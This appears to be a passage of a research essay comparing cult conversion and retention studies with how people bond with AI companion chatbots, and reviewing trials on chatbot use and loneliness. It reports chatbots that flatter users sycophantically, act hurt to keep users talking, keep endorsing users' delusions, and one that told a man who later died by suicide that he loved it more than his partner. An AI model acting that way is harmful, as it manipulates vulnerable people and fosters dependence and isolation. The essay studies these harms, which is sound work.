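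The psychologist Margaret Singer and five colleagues offered an explanation in *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, written for the American Psychological Association in the mid-1980s. They start from the idea that people are free to the extent that they have options and can use them. Deceptive or indirect influence can remove options, hide them, or make people misjudge their consequences. Someone may therefore make a damaging decision while believing that it was voluntary and good for them.

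Deception certainly occurred. Sexton, citing Barker's book, reports that 18% of the American members did not realize they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined.

The report is weaker on how much such techniques achieved. Singer and colleagues define a "totalist" cult partly by its use of manipulation, and their examples include isolating members from former friends and family. Because this definition helps decide which groups to count, it isn't evidence of how often new religious movements isolate people. They concede that no reliable data exist for comparing harm in religious cults with harm in mainstream society. They also estimate that at least ten million Americans had been involved with cultic groups, if only briefly, over about 15 years. They based this estimate partly on turnover, so it implies that a great many people left.

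A board of the association rejected the report in May 1987 for lack of scientific rigor. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the underlying question.

Barker concluded from her own figures that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Two other sociologists, James T. Richardson and Thomas Robbins, stressed the absence of physical force. The subjects of the classic studies of Chinese "thought reform" were prisoners, and even among them many complied for a while without a lasting change of belief. Robbins also objected that coercion ordinarily means a threat that the person recognizes as one. If chanting and peer pressure count as coercion, so does much of ordinary religious life. He and the psychologist Dick Anthony argued, in a passage quoted by Kent and Lindquist, that free will is "not really an empirical concept", so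 no study could show that a convert had lost it.

Langone and other critics of the movements replied that keeping almost 4% of guests after one short program was a remarkable success. By their estimate, only about 1% of the audience came forward at the American evangelist Billy Graham's rallies. Those people then returned to their jobs and families, while the church's recruits became full-time missionaries. The critics added that no responsible expert had claimed that mind control worked on everybody, just as no doctor claims that a painkiller works on every patient.

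The comparison with Graham is weak because his audience had come for an evening, while Barker's guests had agreed to live with the group for days. Those who were still members two years later had also been through far more than one workshop. High success rates are also possible without anything sinister. By Stark's figures, Mormon missionaries converted half of the people they met by arrangement in a Mormon friend's home.

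Langone's logic is sound, though. Ninety-six people in a hundred could resist a technique that had a powerful effect on the other four. Barker's count disproves the claim that the workshops were irresistible, but does not show how much they contributed to the conversions that happened. To find that out, someone would have had to turn away a random half of the applicants and see how many joined anyway.

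Scholars on both sides of the brainwashing debate had a stake in it. Kent and Lindquist, who defend the study of brainwashing, note that scholars from both camps testified as expert witnesses. Robbins and Anthony had been involved in an alternative religious movement. Alexandra Stein and Janja Lalich, who defend the brainwashing concept, had each spent years in what they regard as a political cult. In 1995 Barker acknowledged that social scientists had sometimes withheld unflattering information about the movements because they feared others would use it to justify deprogramming.

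Barker later moved some way toward her opponents. She interviewed a convicted terrorist groomed to be a suicide bomber, and concluded that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". According to Kent and Lindquist, she thought something similar probably happens to some members of closed communities. But someone deep inside such a group is in a very different position from a guest at a weekend workshop.

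### What observers saw of love-bombing

According to Sexton's summary of Barker's account, members of the Unification Church never left guests alone and complimented them constantly. In Liverpool someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco members gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti (1984) describes a weekend she spent at a Unification Church training camp in Northern California, posing as a schoolteacher who knew little about the group. She looked for techniques she associated with brainwashing, such as too little sleep and a poor diet, but she slept until 8:30 or 9:00, and her hosts fed her three meals and about two snacks a day. They also told her at the door whose church it was, although the San Francisco branch had been notorious for hiding this.

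Each day included three lectures, with cheerful songs before and after each. Galanti found the lectures boring and was sure they did not alter her beliefs, but the compliments had more effect. When a member called her one of the most open people she had ever met, Galanti recognized love-bombing at once and was still pleased. She had mentioned she liked to dance, so the others urged her to choreograph a number for the talent show. She had about five minutes to invent it and teach it to 15 people. At least a dozen people then told her it was great, and she enjoyed the praise even though she knew the dance was not great.

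Galanti also noticed herself adjusting to the group. At the end of Saturday everyone said what they had liked best about the day, and most mentioned a lecture or a film about the church. Galanti had liked the volleyball best, but she was afraid of sounding shallow, so she mentioned something she had enjoyed less, meeting so many nice people.

By Sunday she had grown attached to two women and felt guilty about deceiving them. On the way home she asked a friend who was a former member to remind her what was so bad about the church.

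Her experience matches the order that Lofland and Stark found, in which attachment comes before belief. It is weak evidence of anything stronger, because a friendly weekend makes most people like their hosts, and Galanti went home afterward. She decided that "mind control" was too strong a term and that "socialization" was better, since every family and culture shapes people by similar means. She worried that the process was so ordinary that people expecting glassy-eyed zombies may not notice when they are becoming fond of someone who wants to recruit them.

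### Why leaving becomes harder

If the workshops were mostly gentle and unsuccessful, the stronger influence may come later. Kent has argued that groups use brainwashing to retain members rather than recruit them. Lalich likewise thinks groups do not typically use it during recruitment. She uses the term "bounded choice" for the situation of committed members, who still make decisions and are responsible for them, but within a narrow range the group has set.

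The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki turned this idea into a theory. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) he treats brainwashing as only one of several factors that can raise the cost of leaving a religious community. He later suggested measuring exit cost by the amount of money it would take to get someone to leave. If a member would leave for $10,000 one year but would want $100,000 the next, her exit cost has risen. Emotional costs are harder to express in dollars, but Zablocki thought questionnaires could measure them as they measure self-esteem.

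Some barriers to leaving are practical. Newcombe, in *Lessons from Cults and Sectarian Groups*, describes members who have handed over their savings, depend on the group for work and housing, and have cut off their friends and all other outside support. Some do not know which organizations could help them, or mistrust those organizations after years of hearing that the outside world is hostile.

A skeptical friend outside the group might object during recruitment, and can also offer a place to go after the person has joined. If a woman moves into a group's house while she still has a job and two close friends across town, and has second thoughts in the first month, she can sleep on a friend's sofa and go to work the next morning. After three years without outside contact, she would have to find a home and a job among strangers. Leaving would then be harder, even if she likes the group no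 better than she did at the start.

Leaving can also become difficult very soon after joining. The sociologist Robert Balch's *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult* (1980) reports an interview with a man of 58 who had left his wife and home to join a group that expected UFOs to take its followers to heaven. When he arrived at the camp, the other members appalled him, and he called them "a bunch of flakes". He stayed for a time because he had cut too many ties to go back. Many other recruits had given away almost everything they owned, and some had seen their names in the newspapers.

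Children born into a movement may have the most to lose by leaving, since their parents are members. Many of them put off leaving to avoid a break with their families, according to Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016). Yet Barker found that a large majority of the first generation born into the Unification Church had left it, so having a lot to lose can delay people for years without stopping them from leaving.

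That is a problem for a theory of retention, and Barker's general view is a bigger one. *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* reports her view that these groups are worse than other social groups at keeping members, despite all the love-bombing and guilt. Anthony added that Zablocki himself had no evidence that turnover was lower in the most controlling movements than in other new religions.

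Zablocki answered that turnover is the wrong measure, because a group can lose most of its recruits and still have a stable core of people who feel unable to leave. Barker's figures allow for this, since the theory would apply to the fewer than 40 in 1,000 who were still members after two years, and those who left early tell us little about them. But the people who stayed may have been the ones who liked the life best from the beginning, which would be selection rather than a trap. Only measuring the same people before and after they join could separate the two explanations. In *Methodological Fallacies in Anthony's Critique of Exit Cost Analysis*, Zablocki (2005) says he wants to show only that a testable theory exists, not that brainwashing happens in new religious movements.

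Twist argues in *How Beliefs May Come and Go* that "brainwashing", though widely discredited as a term, can serve as a figure of speech for what happens to a group's core members. Their commitment deepens over the years until the group's beliefs shape how they weigh staying against leaving. Even core members may leave once they no longer find those beliefs compelling.

None of this strictly requires a large organization. Singer and colleagues describe "cultic relationships", which they define by induced dependency, and Stein thinks brainwashing can happen between just two people. If a chatbot reproduced these dynamics, it would have to do so through a relationship of this kind.

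### Conversion, alternation and rewriting the past

A person can stay in a group for years without a fundamental change of identity. In 1970 the sociologist Richard Travisano distinguished conversion from alternation after comparing Jews who had become fundamentalist Christians with Jews who had become Unitarians. Those who became fundamentalists had converted, meaning that they had broken with their old identity, and their families usually saw it that way too. Becoming a Unitarian was an alternation, because the person's earlier view of the world already allowed for the new identity.

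Thomas Pilarzyk applied the distinction to two of the movements that Greil and Rudy compared. They report that he found conversion among the Hare Krishnas but only alternation, the milder change, in the Divine Light Mission. Greil and Rudy classified the outside ties of both groups' members as absent or neutralized. If both judgments are right, people can lose touch with their old friends without converting, so isolation is poor evidence of conversion.

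Researchers therefore needed signs of conversion itself. In 1983 David Snow and Richard Machalek proposed identifying converts by how they talk. By their account, converts reinterpret their life story, explain almost everything with one set of ideas, refuse to compare their faith with any other, and speak as believers in every situation. Clifford Staples and Armand Mauss tested these four signs on a small sample of evangelical Christians and found that only reinterpreting one's life story was unique to converts. Committed believers raised in the faith also showed the other three.

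The best sign of conversion therefore also makes converts unreliable witnesses to their own past. Barker's 1986 review adds that accounts of both joining and leaving become more selective over time. Former members removed by deprogrammers condemned their old groups much more than those who had left on their own. In Stuart Wright's study of voluntary leavers, 91% said their participation had been entirely voluntary.

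Deprogrammers may have taught members to see themselves as victims, or families may have hired them mainly in the worst cases. Either way, psychologists who drew mostly on deprogrammed members heard unusually negative accounts of membership. A sociologist who spoke only to contented members would have had a sample skewed the other way.

### Acting like a convert

Balch found another reason to be careful with appearances. In 1975 he secretly joined the UFO group, which had almost 200 followers, and stayed for seven weeks. He later interviewed 36 people who had dropped out. He defended the secrecy as the only way to see how members behaved when no outsider was watching.

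The leaders, a couple who called themselves Bo and Peep, told followers to give up friends, family, jobs and possessions. Some parents never heard from their children again. Others got short, impersonal letters full of strange religious phrases. "It's not like him," said one mother in Oregon. Members spent hours a day sitting with their eyes closed, "tuning in" to beings at the next level of existence. They called their bodies "vehicles". At public meetings they stared blankly at the audience and recited stock answers.

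Within a day, recruits could make what looked to an outsider like a wholesale change of personality. Nine others arrived on the same day as Balch and were already using the group's jargon, so at first he could not tell them from the established members. His assigned partner went from campsite to campsite on her first evening, asking what rules she would have to follow.

Many members privately had doubts. Balch's partner admitted that when she tried to tune in, she only thought about tuning in. At meetings she still described receiving messages, and other members were shocked when she left. A couple who were supposed to be preparing spiritually for one of the largest public meetings went to see a Robert Redford film. A former piano tuner, whom others considered one of the most advanced members, kept his tools in the trunk of his car in case the prophecy failed.

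The leaders discouraged open doubt, so members mainly saw each other acting confident. Even Balch, who was acting too, mistook this for conviction. He concluded that recruits first learn to act like converts, that real belief develops later if at all, and that it rises and falls even among long-standing members. If he is right, most of what alarmed the parents can be explained without brainwashing. Similarly, when chatbot users adopt a new vocabulary online, their beliefs may not have changed.

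Doubt was probably less common than Balch's interviews suggest, since everyone he interviewed had left the group. Some of those who stayed came to believe completely. The group later took the name Heaven's Gate, and in 1997 Bo and 38 followers killed themselves, believing that a spacecraft would collect them. Several had been members since the 1970s.

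## Which conditions of conversion a chatbot can meet

Three of Lofland and Stark's seven conditions describe a person before meeting the movement: tension, a religious approach to problems, and disappointment with the churches. The other four describe the meeting and what follows: the turning point, the affective bond, the state of outside ties, and intensive interaction. A chatbot could meet some of these conditions more easily than Moon's missionaries did, but others only if the conditions are interpreted loosely.

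### What users bring with them

A user would meet the condition of tension if they had been acutely unhappy about some part of life for a long time before the first conversation. Many companion users describe something like this. According to Scientific American, former users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed down, told the researcher Jaime Banks that they had experienced loss or isolation. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites Xie and Pentina's finding that people became attached to a chatbot when they were distressed and had little human company, and its replies comforted them.

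People also start using AI companions for reasons other than unhappiness. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Chinese-speaking users, whose main reason for starting was curiosity about a trend. Twenty-one mentioned the same influencer, and friends had recommended an app to five.

The closest counterpart to a religious approach to problems is a readiness to look to a relationship for the answer, where someone else might see a doctor or change jobs. Some users also meet the original, religious condition. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* describes people who include AI in their spiritual beliefs without showing signs of paranoia or delusion.

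Moon's converts had tried several churches and found them lifeless. A chatbot user would be a seeker in a similar sense if they had tried the usual sources of company or help and given up on them. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) quotes a user on the autism spectrum who felt that people judged them for oversharing. Another user, after bad experiences with dating, said of the companion, "I know he won't hurt me". *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, cites a member who wrote that the relationship had achieved what years of therapy had not.

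Of these four conditions, the turning point fits best. *Digital Companionship* (2025) includes a 41-year-old woman who was isolated after her divorce and found warmth and comfort in a chatbot. One of the Chinese-speaking interviewees modeled a companion on her dead grandmother. At first it seemed to her like a stereotype of an old person, and it kept insisting on an early bedtime. Then she wished it good health, and its reply made her break down in tears as she crossed the street.

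Snow and Phillips's objection applies here too, since almost any moment can look like a turning point in hindsight. But if an app stores the date of a user's first message, a researcher can compare it with the date of a divorce or funeral instead of relying on the user's memory.

### The bond, the contact and the silence

A user would meet the condition of an affective bond by feeling warmly toward one particular chatbot, even while doubting that anybody was there. The Soulmate users knew that their companions were not people, and told Banks something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". A bond also doesn't depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person. Research cited in *If I Can See You* (2026) shows that people often treat computers politely and expect reciprocity from them while fully aware that they are machines.

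At least five of the 30 interviewees in *The AI Amplifier Effect* described their relationship as virtual at first and real later. Similarly, Miss Lee lived among Moon's followers before she accepted their message. But she came to believe a doctrine about God and history, whereas these users changed their minds about the companion itself.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, makes the stronger claim that users become attached to AI companions in the sense used in attachment theory. He argues that they try to stay close to the companion, suffer when they are apart from it, turn to it for comfort, and feel secure enough because of it to explore the world. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

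De Freitas himself considers the evidence on security and exploration the most tentative. The review Dolan reported contradicts him about attachment, but a chatbot can meet Lofland and Stark's condition whichever is right.

Intensive interaction would mean talking every day or even every hour, which is easier to arrange with a chatbot. Moon's followers had to persuade people to move into shared houses for that much contact, while chatbot users can talk on the phones they already carry. In a study of 14 Replika users that De Freitas describes, some kept the app open while they worked, and others talked to it over lunch or before bed.

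Many people never reach that point. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed chat histories donated by 130 users of Character.AI and Replika. The histories averaged 439 turns, but half of the users had 47 or fewer. The conversations also differ in content. Moon's followers tied everyday events to their doctrine, whereas a companion that receives a photo of someone's lunch will probably just comment on the food.

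Outside ties would count as absent or neutralized if nobody close to the user both knew about the relationship and felt able to object. This is easy to arrange with a chatbot. A Replika user in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) felt safe confiding because there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a man with many artist friends who strongly opposed AI lied to them about using it. A participant in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) told their adult children that the AI was for business.

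Like the German immigrant who didn't tell his mother, these users kept quiet because they expected disapproval, and no leader had to instruct them to. But their silence meets only part of the condition, because the artists are still the man's friends and might find out.

### What a companion does not ask for

When a member of Moon's group wavered, other members were there to persuade them to stay. A companion acts alone, and the user can end the conversation by closing the app. Online communities partly make up for this. Members of the Reddit community celebrate engagements to their AI partners and wear rings, and seven of the Chinese-speaking interviewees shared conversations and advice in similar communities. But each member has a different partner, and the members share no common creed. These communities are also made up of people, so joining one can add to a user's human ties.

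An AI companion does not require users to move in with a group, leave a job or hand over their wages. Greil and Rudy could not tell whether stigma or the break with earlier roles did more to weaken members' ties to people outside the group. Companion users keep their jobs and homes but often face ridicule, so studying them could help show whether stigma alone weakens such ties.

Leaving is also cheaper, at least early on. One interviewee gave up on one companion after another because she disliked their voices.

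A chatbot has a company behind it rather than a recruiter with a mission. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, told TechRadar that commercial interests had shaped the choices of chatbots' creators. A movement wants members who will work, give money and bring in others. Companion apps typically make money from engagement, as De Freitas notes, so a user who chats every night but believes nothing in particular is a complete success for the company, whereas Moon's followers would have regarded the same person as a partisan spectator.

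The company behind a chatbot has no reason to object to a user's friends, except that they compete for the user's time. It may still isolate people unintentionally. De Freitas points to companions that act hurt when a user tries to end a conversation. The user then has to give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to need care. De Freitas suggests that people who care for a companion may have less care left for family and friends.

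### Whose opinions the user comes to accept

If conversion means coming to accept the opinions of one's friends, it requires friends who have opinions. Most AI companions have no doctrine like Miss Lee's, and sycophancy pushes their replies toward whatever the user already thinks.

Users can also rewrite a companion, which converts cannot do with a missionary. *Technological folie à deux* points out that someone who dislikes a chatbot's persona can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* modeled her companion on a man who had rejected her, and wrote into its instructions that he did not like her. When she asked if she could be his girlfriend, the companion said no, and she felt that the man himself had rejected her again.

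A chatbot therefore seems more likely to amplify a view than to replace it, so alternation would be the usual result and conversion would be rare. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who wrote stories about cosmology with a chatbot and developed a deep relationship with it, based on a new mysticism they had created along the way.

However, a chatbot that amplifies a delusion does more than echo it. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had delusions while using chatbots. They compared two statistical models. In the first, delusional messages from either the user or the chatbot could affect what the other wrote next. In the second, the chatbot had no effect on the user. The first model fitted the logs much better.

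A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the stronger one. The largest cumulative effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

Mehta and colleagues recruited partly through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so their sample is weak evidence about ordinary users. They also caution that one message can predict the next without causing it.

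The difference between amplifying a view and replacing it is a matter of degree. Moon's converts, for example, believed in active spirits before they met Miss Lee. Greil and Rudy remark that anyone who looks hard enough can find some match between an old outlook and a new one.

### Four rival comparisons

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) compares one chatbot's tactics to those of abusive partners and sect leaders. The chatbot had written "I feel that you love me more than her" to a man who later died by suicide. The comparison to an abusive partner fits better, because in that sentence the chatbot did not ask the man to change his beliefs.

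In 2007 Evan Stark (not the sociologist of religion) described partner violence as a sustained pattern of domination that narrows a person's freedom. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) adds that controlling partners usually present their demands as love, worry or protection. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) uses this theory to list things to look for in a chatbot's output, including isolation, secrecy, surveillance and dependency.

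The comparison to a controlling partner suits a companion that criticizes the user's friends, but not companions in general. Unlike a chatbot, a controlling partner can wait outside the victim's workplace, and the victim cannot edit the partner's personality. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* had the power herself, and she bullied her companion over trivial matters and enjoyed his constant apologies.

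Psychiatrists used the term *folie à deux* for a delusion shared by two people in a close relationship, typically with one of them dominant and both cut off from people who might correct them. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, argue that a person and a chatbot can get into a similar state, even though the chatbot believes nothing and has nothing to lose. A friend who disagrees might walk out, but a chatbot adds a disclaimer and keeps talking. The user can then explain the disclaimer away, perhaps by deciding that something is holding the real companion back. To the user, worried relatives seem to be dismissing a relationship that feels real.

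The soldier in Oklahoma dismissed his mother's letter in much the same way, drawing on other members' experiences. Brosnahan and Lipińska make a philosophical argument about rare cases and accept that the overwhelming majority of conversations with chatbots are benign. Their comparison helps explain how a belief survives correction, but it fits poorly with the many users who are fond of a companion and have no delusion.

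Fans form bonds with singers and actors who do not know they exist, which researchers call parasocial relationships. These fans are a good comparison for people who love an AI companion and know that the love is one-sided. But *Frictionless Love* (2026) notes that companions simulate reciprocity and emotional memory, and De Freitas adds that companions can appeal to the user for care. Being a fan also gives people little reason to drop their friends, so this comparison predicts bonds without isolation.

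*Frictionless Love* also considers companion use as a possible behavioral addiction. If a companion is mainly a time-consuming habit, the number of hours is what matters. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, concludes that a companion can replace offline conversations when it becomes easier to reach than other people.

This is the simplest account of displacement, and researchers can test it against the conversion model. If only hours count, two people who spend equal time with a companion should lose touch with their friends equally, regardless of whether the friends know about the companion or what it says about them. Under the conversion model, both should matter a great deal.

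### What the conversion model predicts

If the research on religious movements carries over, companions should isolate some users and not others. In several of the groups Greil and Rudy examined, bonds within the group were important, but members kept their outside ties. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found emotional overreliance more often than observable harm. Emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy, appeared in 63.2% of 114 conversations, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%.

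The category of harm covers more than isolation, and a transcript shows harm only if it comes up in the conversation. A randomized trial would be a better test of the prediction. The prediction would be wrong if most ordinary users lost contact with other people after researchers assigned them a companion.

Isolation should be worse for users whose outside ties are already weak, since workshop guests with few affiliations were the most likely to join Moon's church. This is hard to measure because someone who sees one friend a month has little contact left to lose. If a study counted only hours with friends, the largest drop might appear among the most sociable users. A more informative study would compare whether lonely people with an AI companion make new friends more slowly than equally lonely people without one.

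Stigma and secrecy should also make matters worse. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described significant and sometimes severe consequences of telling others about a companion, and those who had noticed harms in their own use did not stop. To test this, researchers would have to ask users who knows about the companion and how those people reacted. They would also have to account for users who hide the relationship because it is already causing problems.

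A companion that disparages the user's family and friends would probably do more damage than an equally affectionate one that speaks well of them, because it gives the user a ready answer to objections, as Moon's followers did for one another. By contrast, one woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* designed a lively, confident companion that encouraged her to go out and meet people. Researchers could hardly justify assigning volunteers to a chatbot that disparaged their families and friends, but they could compare a companion that encourages users to meet people with a neutral one.

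Isolation should be milder where family and friends know about the companion and accept it. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* includes the companion in some intimate moments with a human partner. Another, whose husband asked for the relationship to stop, replied that the companion "is very important to me, I love him". A spouse's objection can have a very different result, as when the newly married student gave up Moon's group for his wife.

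A family's acceptance of an AI companion should not weaken the user's attachment to it. According to Richardson and Stewart, religious conversion is easier when relatives approve, so users whose families approve might become more attached to a companion while keeping their friends. If these users were both less isolated and less attached, a more likely explanation than family approval would be that their attachment was mild from the start and gave their families little to object to.

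De Freitas predicts that if companions draw care away from people, users who feel responsible for a companion or guilty about leaving it will withdraw more from other people. He expects this link to hold even among users who seek the same amount of comfort from their companions.

If chatbots mostly return users' own opinions, different users' beliefs should change in different directions. The many users who described the same mystical force in Spiralism are evidence against this. The chatbots must have supplied part of the doctrine if people came to believe in the Spiral without reading about it or being in touch with one another, but if the belief appeared only among people who read the same forums, they could have learned it from each other.

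## Experiments on companion use, loneliness and time with other people

Heavy chatbot users report more loneliness in surveys. This could be because chatbots displace time with other people, or because lonely people use chatbots more. A randomized trial can separate these explanations because randomly choosing who talks to a chatbot should make the groups about equally lonely at the start. Any difference at the end must come from the chatbot, chance, or more people dropping out of one group than the other.

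Loneliness, however, is a feeling, and it can ease even when someone remains isolated from other people. A chatbot could make a user feel less lonely and so remove a reason to call a friend. In a trial that measured only loneliness, this would look like a success even if the user's ties to other people had weakened. Several of the best-known trials measured little besides loneliness.

### Relief after a conversation

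The earliest results are dated because they come from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to spend 15 minutes chatting with a GPT-3 chatbot, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who used the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a stranger. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became about five points lonelier.

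A second experiment lasted a week. For 15 minutes a day, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion that remembered earlier conversations, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. A conversation lowered loneliness by about six points on average, or 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically differ from the average). Loneliness dropped again with each day's conversation, but the drops did not add up over the week. It declined at least as fast over the week among people who had no chatbot. In his later review, De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable.

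The chatbot's manner made a large difference to how people felt. In a third experiment, with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a talk with a caring companion and by 2.1 points after one with a formal assistant built on the same model. People also rated how much the chatbot had made them feel heard, giving the companion 71 points out of 100 and the assistant 25.

Participants who answer the same loneliness questions before and after a 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot may guess what result the researchers hope for. De Freitas and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving out the first questionnaire in a final experiment, and companion users still reported less loneliness than the comparison groups. But even an honest answer given a minute after the conversation is weak evidence of how lonely someone will be a month later.

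Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether texting a supportive chatbot every day reduces loneliness over time. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, text the chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting the chatbot was no better at reducing loneliness than writing in the journal.

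*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the chatbot relieved loneliness less than a person did, even though its messages contained more empathy than the students' did and people felt less negative right after texting it. But they showed it much less empathy in return. A third of the students who texted a person swapped contact details at the end, whereas very few of those who texted the chatbot kept talking to it.

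The student pairs had an advantage because they met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The journal is also the more realistic comparison for many lonely people, who won't be given a willing stranger to text. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are.

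### Heavier users in a four-week trial

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial that people cite most often as evidence that chatbots make users lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a kind of topic (personal, non-personal or the user's choice). They measured loneliness, socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

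People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less social than lighter users who had started with the same scores. The differences are very small, with a coefficient for loneliness of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. If the main result measures daily time in standard deviations, as the trial's week-by-week table does, someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average finished 0.03 points lonelier than an average user. Because the scale averages eight questions, this is equivalent to one in four of these heavier users giving a single answer one step lonelier.

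Socializing was 0.05 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence was 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference in dependence was the largest, at about a seventh of a standard deviation.

The researchers did not assign how much time participants spent with the chatbot each day, so this part of the trial is correlational. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the month, such as a breakup, that could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

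In another trial, reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list. Kai combines open conversation with exercises from several kinds of psychotherapy, and clinicians review messages that suggest acute distress. Very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as those who were not lonely, although both were given the same program. When lonely people choose to use a chatbot more, as they did here, the result could be a correlation like the one in the ChatGPT trial.

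The students with Kai also did well. Their anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 on a 21-point scale, while it rose to about 8.7 in both of the other groups, and most of the difference remained three months later among the 64% who still answered. So a chatbot can give distressed people lasting help, at least if it delivers therapy under supervision. Shoshani and colleagues used loneliness to predict who would benefit, so their results don't show how Kai affected the students' friendships.

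Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell by about 0.02 points across all nine groups, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain this. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared active users with people who kept using AI as usual. Active users reported an 18% rise in withdrawal-related dependence on AI, while the comparison group reported an 18% rise in another sign of dependence, failing to cut down. Without that comparison, the active users' result could look like the start of an addiction.

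The randomized comparisons in the ChatGPT trial gave mixed results. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.11 points. Those who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. If discussing personal topics with a chatbot quickly produced dependence, they should have been more dependent.

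Even these figures are not purely experimental, because they come from comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot. The expressive voice led people to talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time therefore removes one way a more engaging chatbot might do harm.

### Trials that measured contact with other people

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play non-AI word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Four times during the study, participants completed a 20-question loneliness scale and an 18-question social health scale, which included items such as "I feel I belong in my community". Replika had no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships.

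With about 90 people in each group, a trial like this will usually miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, unless the repeated questionnaires make it much more precise. It makes a large effect on the average person unlikely, but it can't rule out an effect the size of those in the larger trials.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that users who most wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like, with experiences and a mind of its own. Those who saw it that way reported that it had a stronger effect on their interactions with family and friends. The researchers propose that wanting company leads people to humanize the chatbot, which then gives the conversations more influence on their other relationships.

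The researchers measured how strong the influence was, but not whether it was good or bad. A woman who said Replika had greatly helped her relationship with her sister would have scored the same as one who said it had greatly harmed hers. They also did not randomly assign anyone to see the chatbot as human-like, so people who feel everything strongly might have given high answers to both sets of questions.

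Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano checked who was still chatting with Replika or playing the word games. They had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games, and according to De Freitas the games were the more habit-forming of the two. Few people seem to form a habit of using a companion just because someone paid them to try it. Ordinary Replika users differ in that they sought one out.

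The clearest evidence of displacement comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which researchers paid 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Participants were people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

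Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A randomly chosen person from that group would be less lonely than one from the group that gave up AI for less time about 53 times in 100. Face-to-face contact increased by 0.18 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also felt better supported. The average difference in time spent socializing, 0.13 standard deviations, was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups widened significantly from day to day. Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who responded.

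For 84% of the participants, work and other practical tasks were the most frequent use of ChatGPT, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so this was not a study of companion users. Some participants wrote that they had gone back to asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot can therefore replace human contact without any emotional bond, by answering questions that people used to ask each other.

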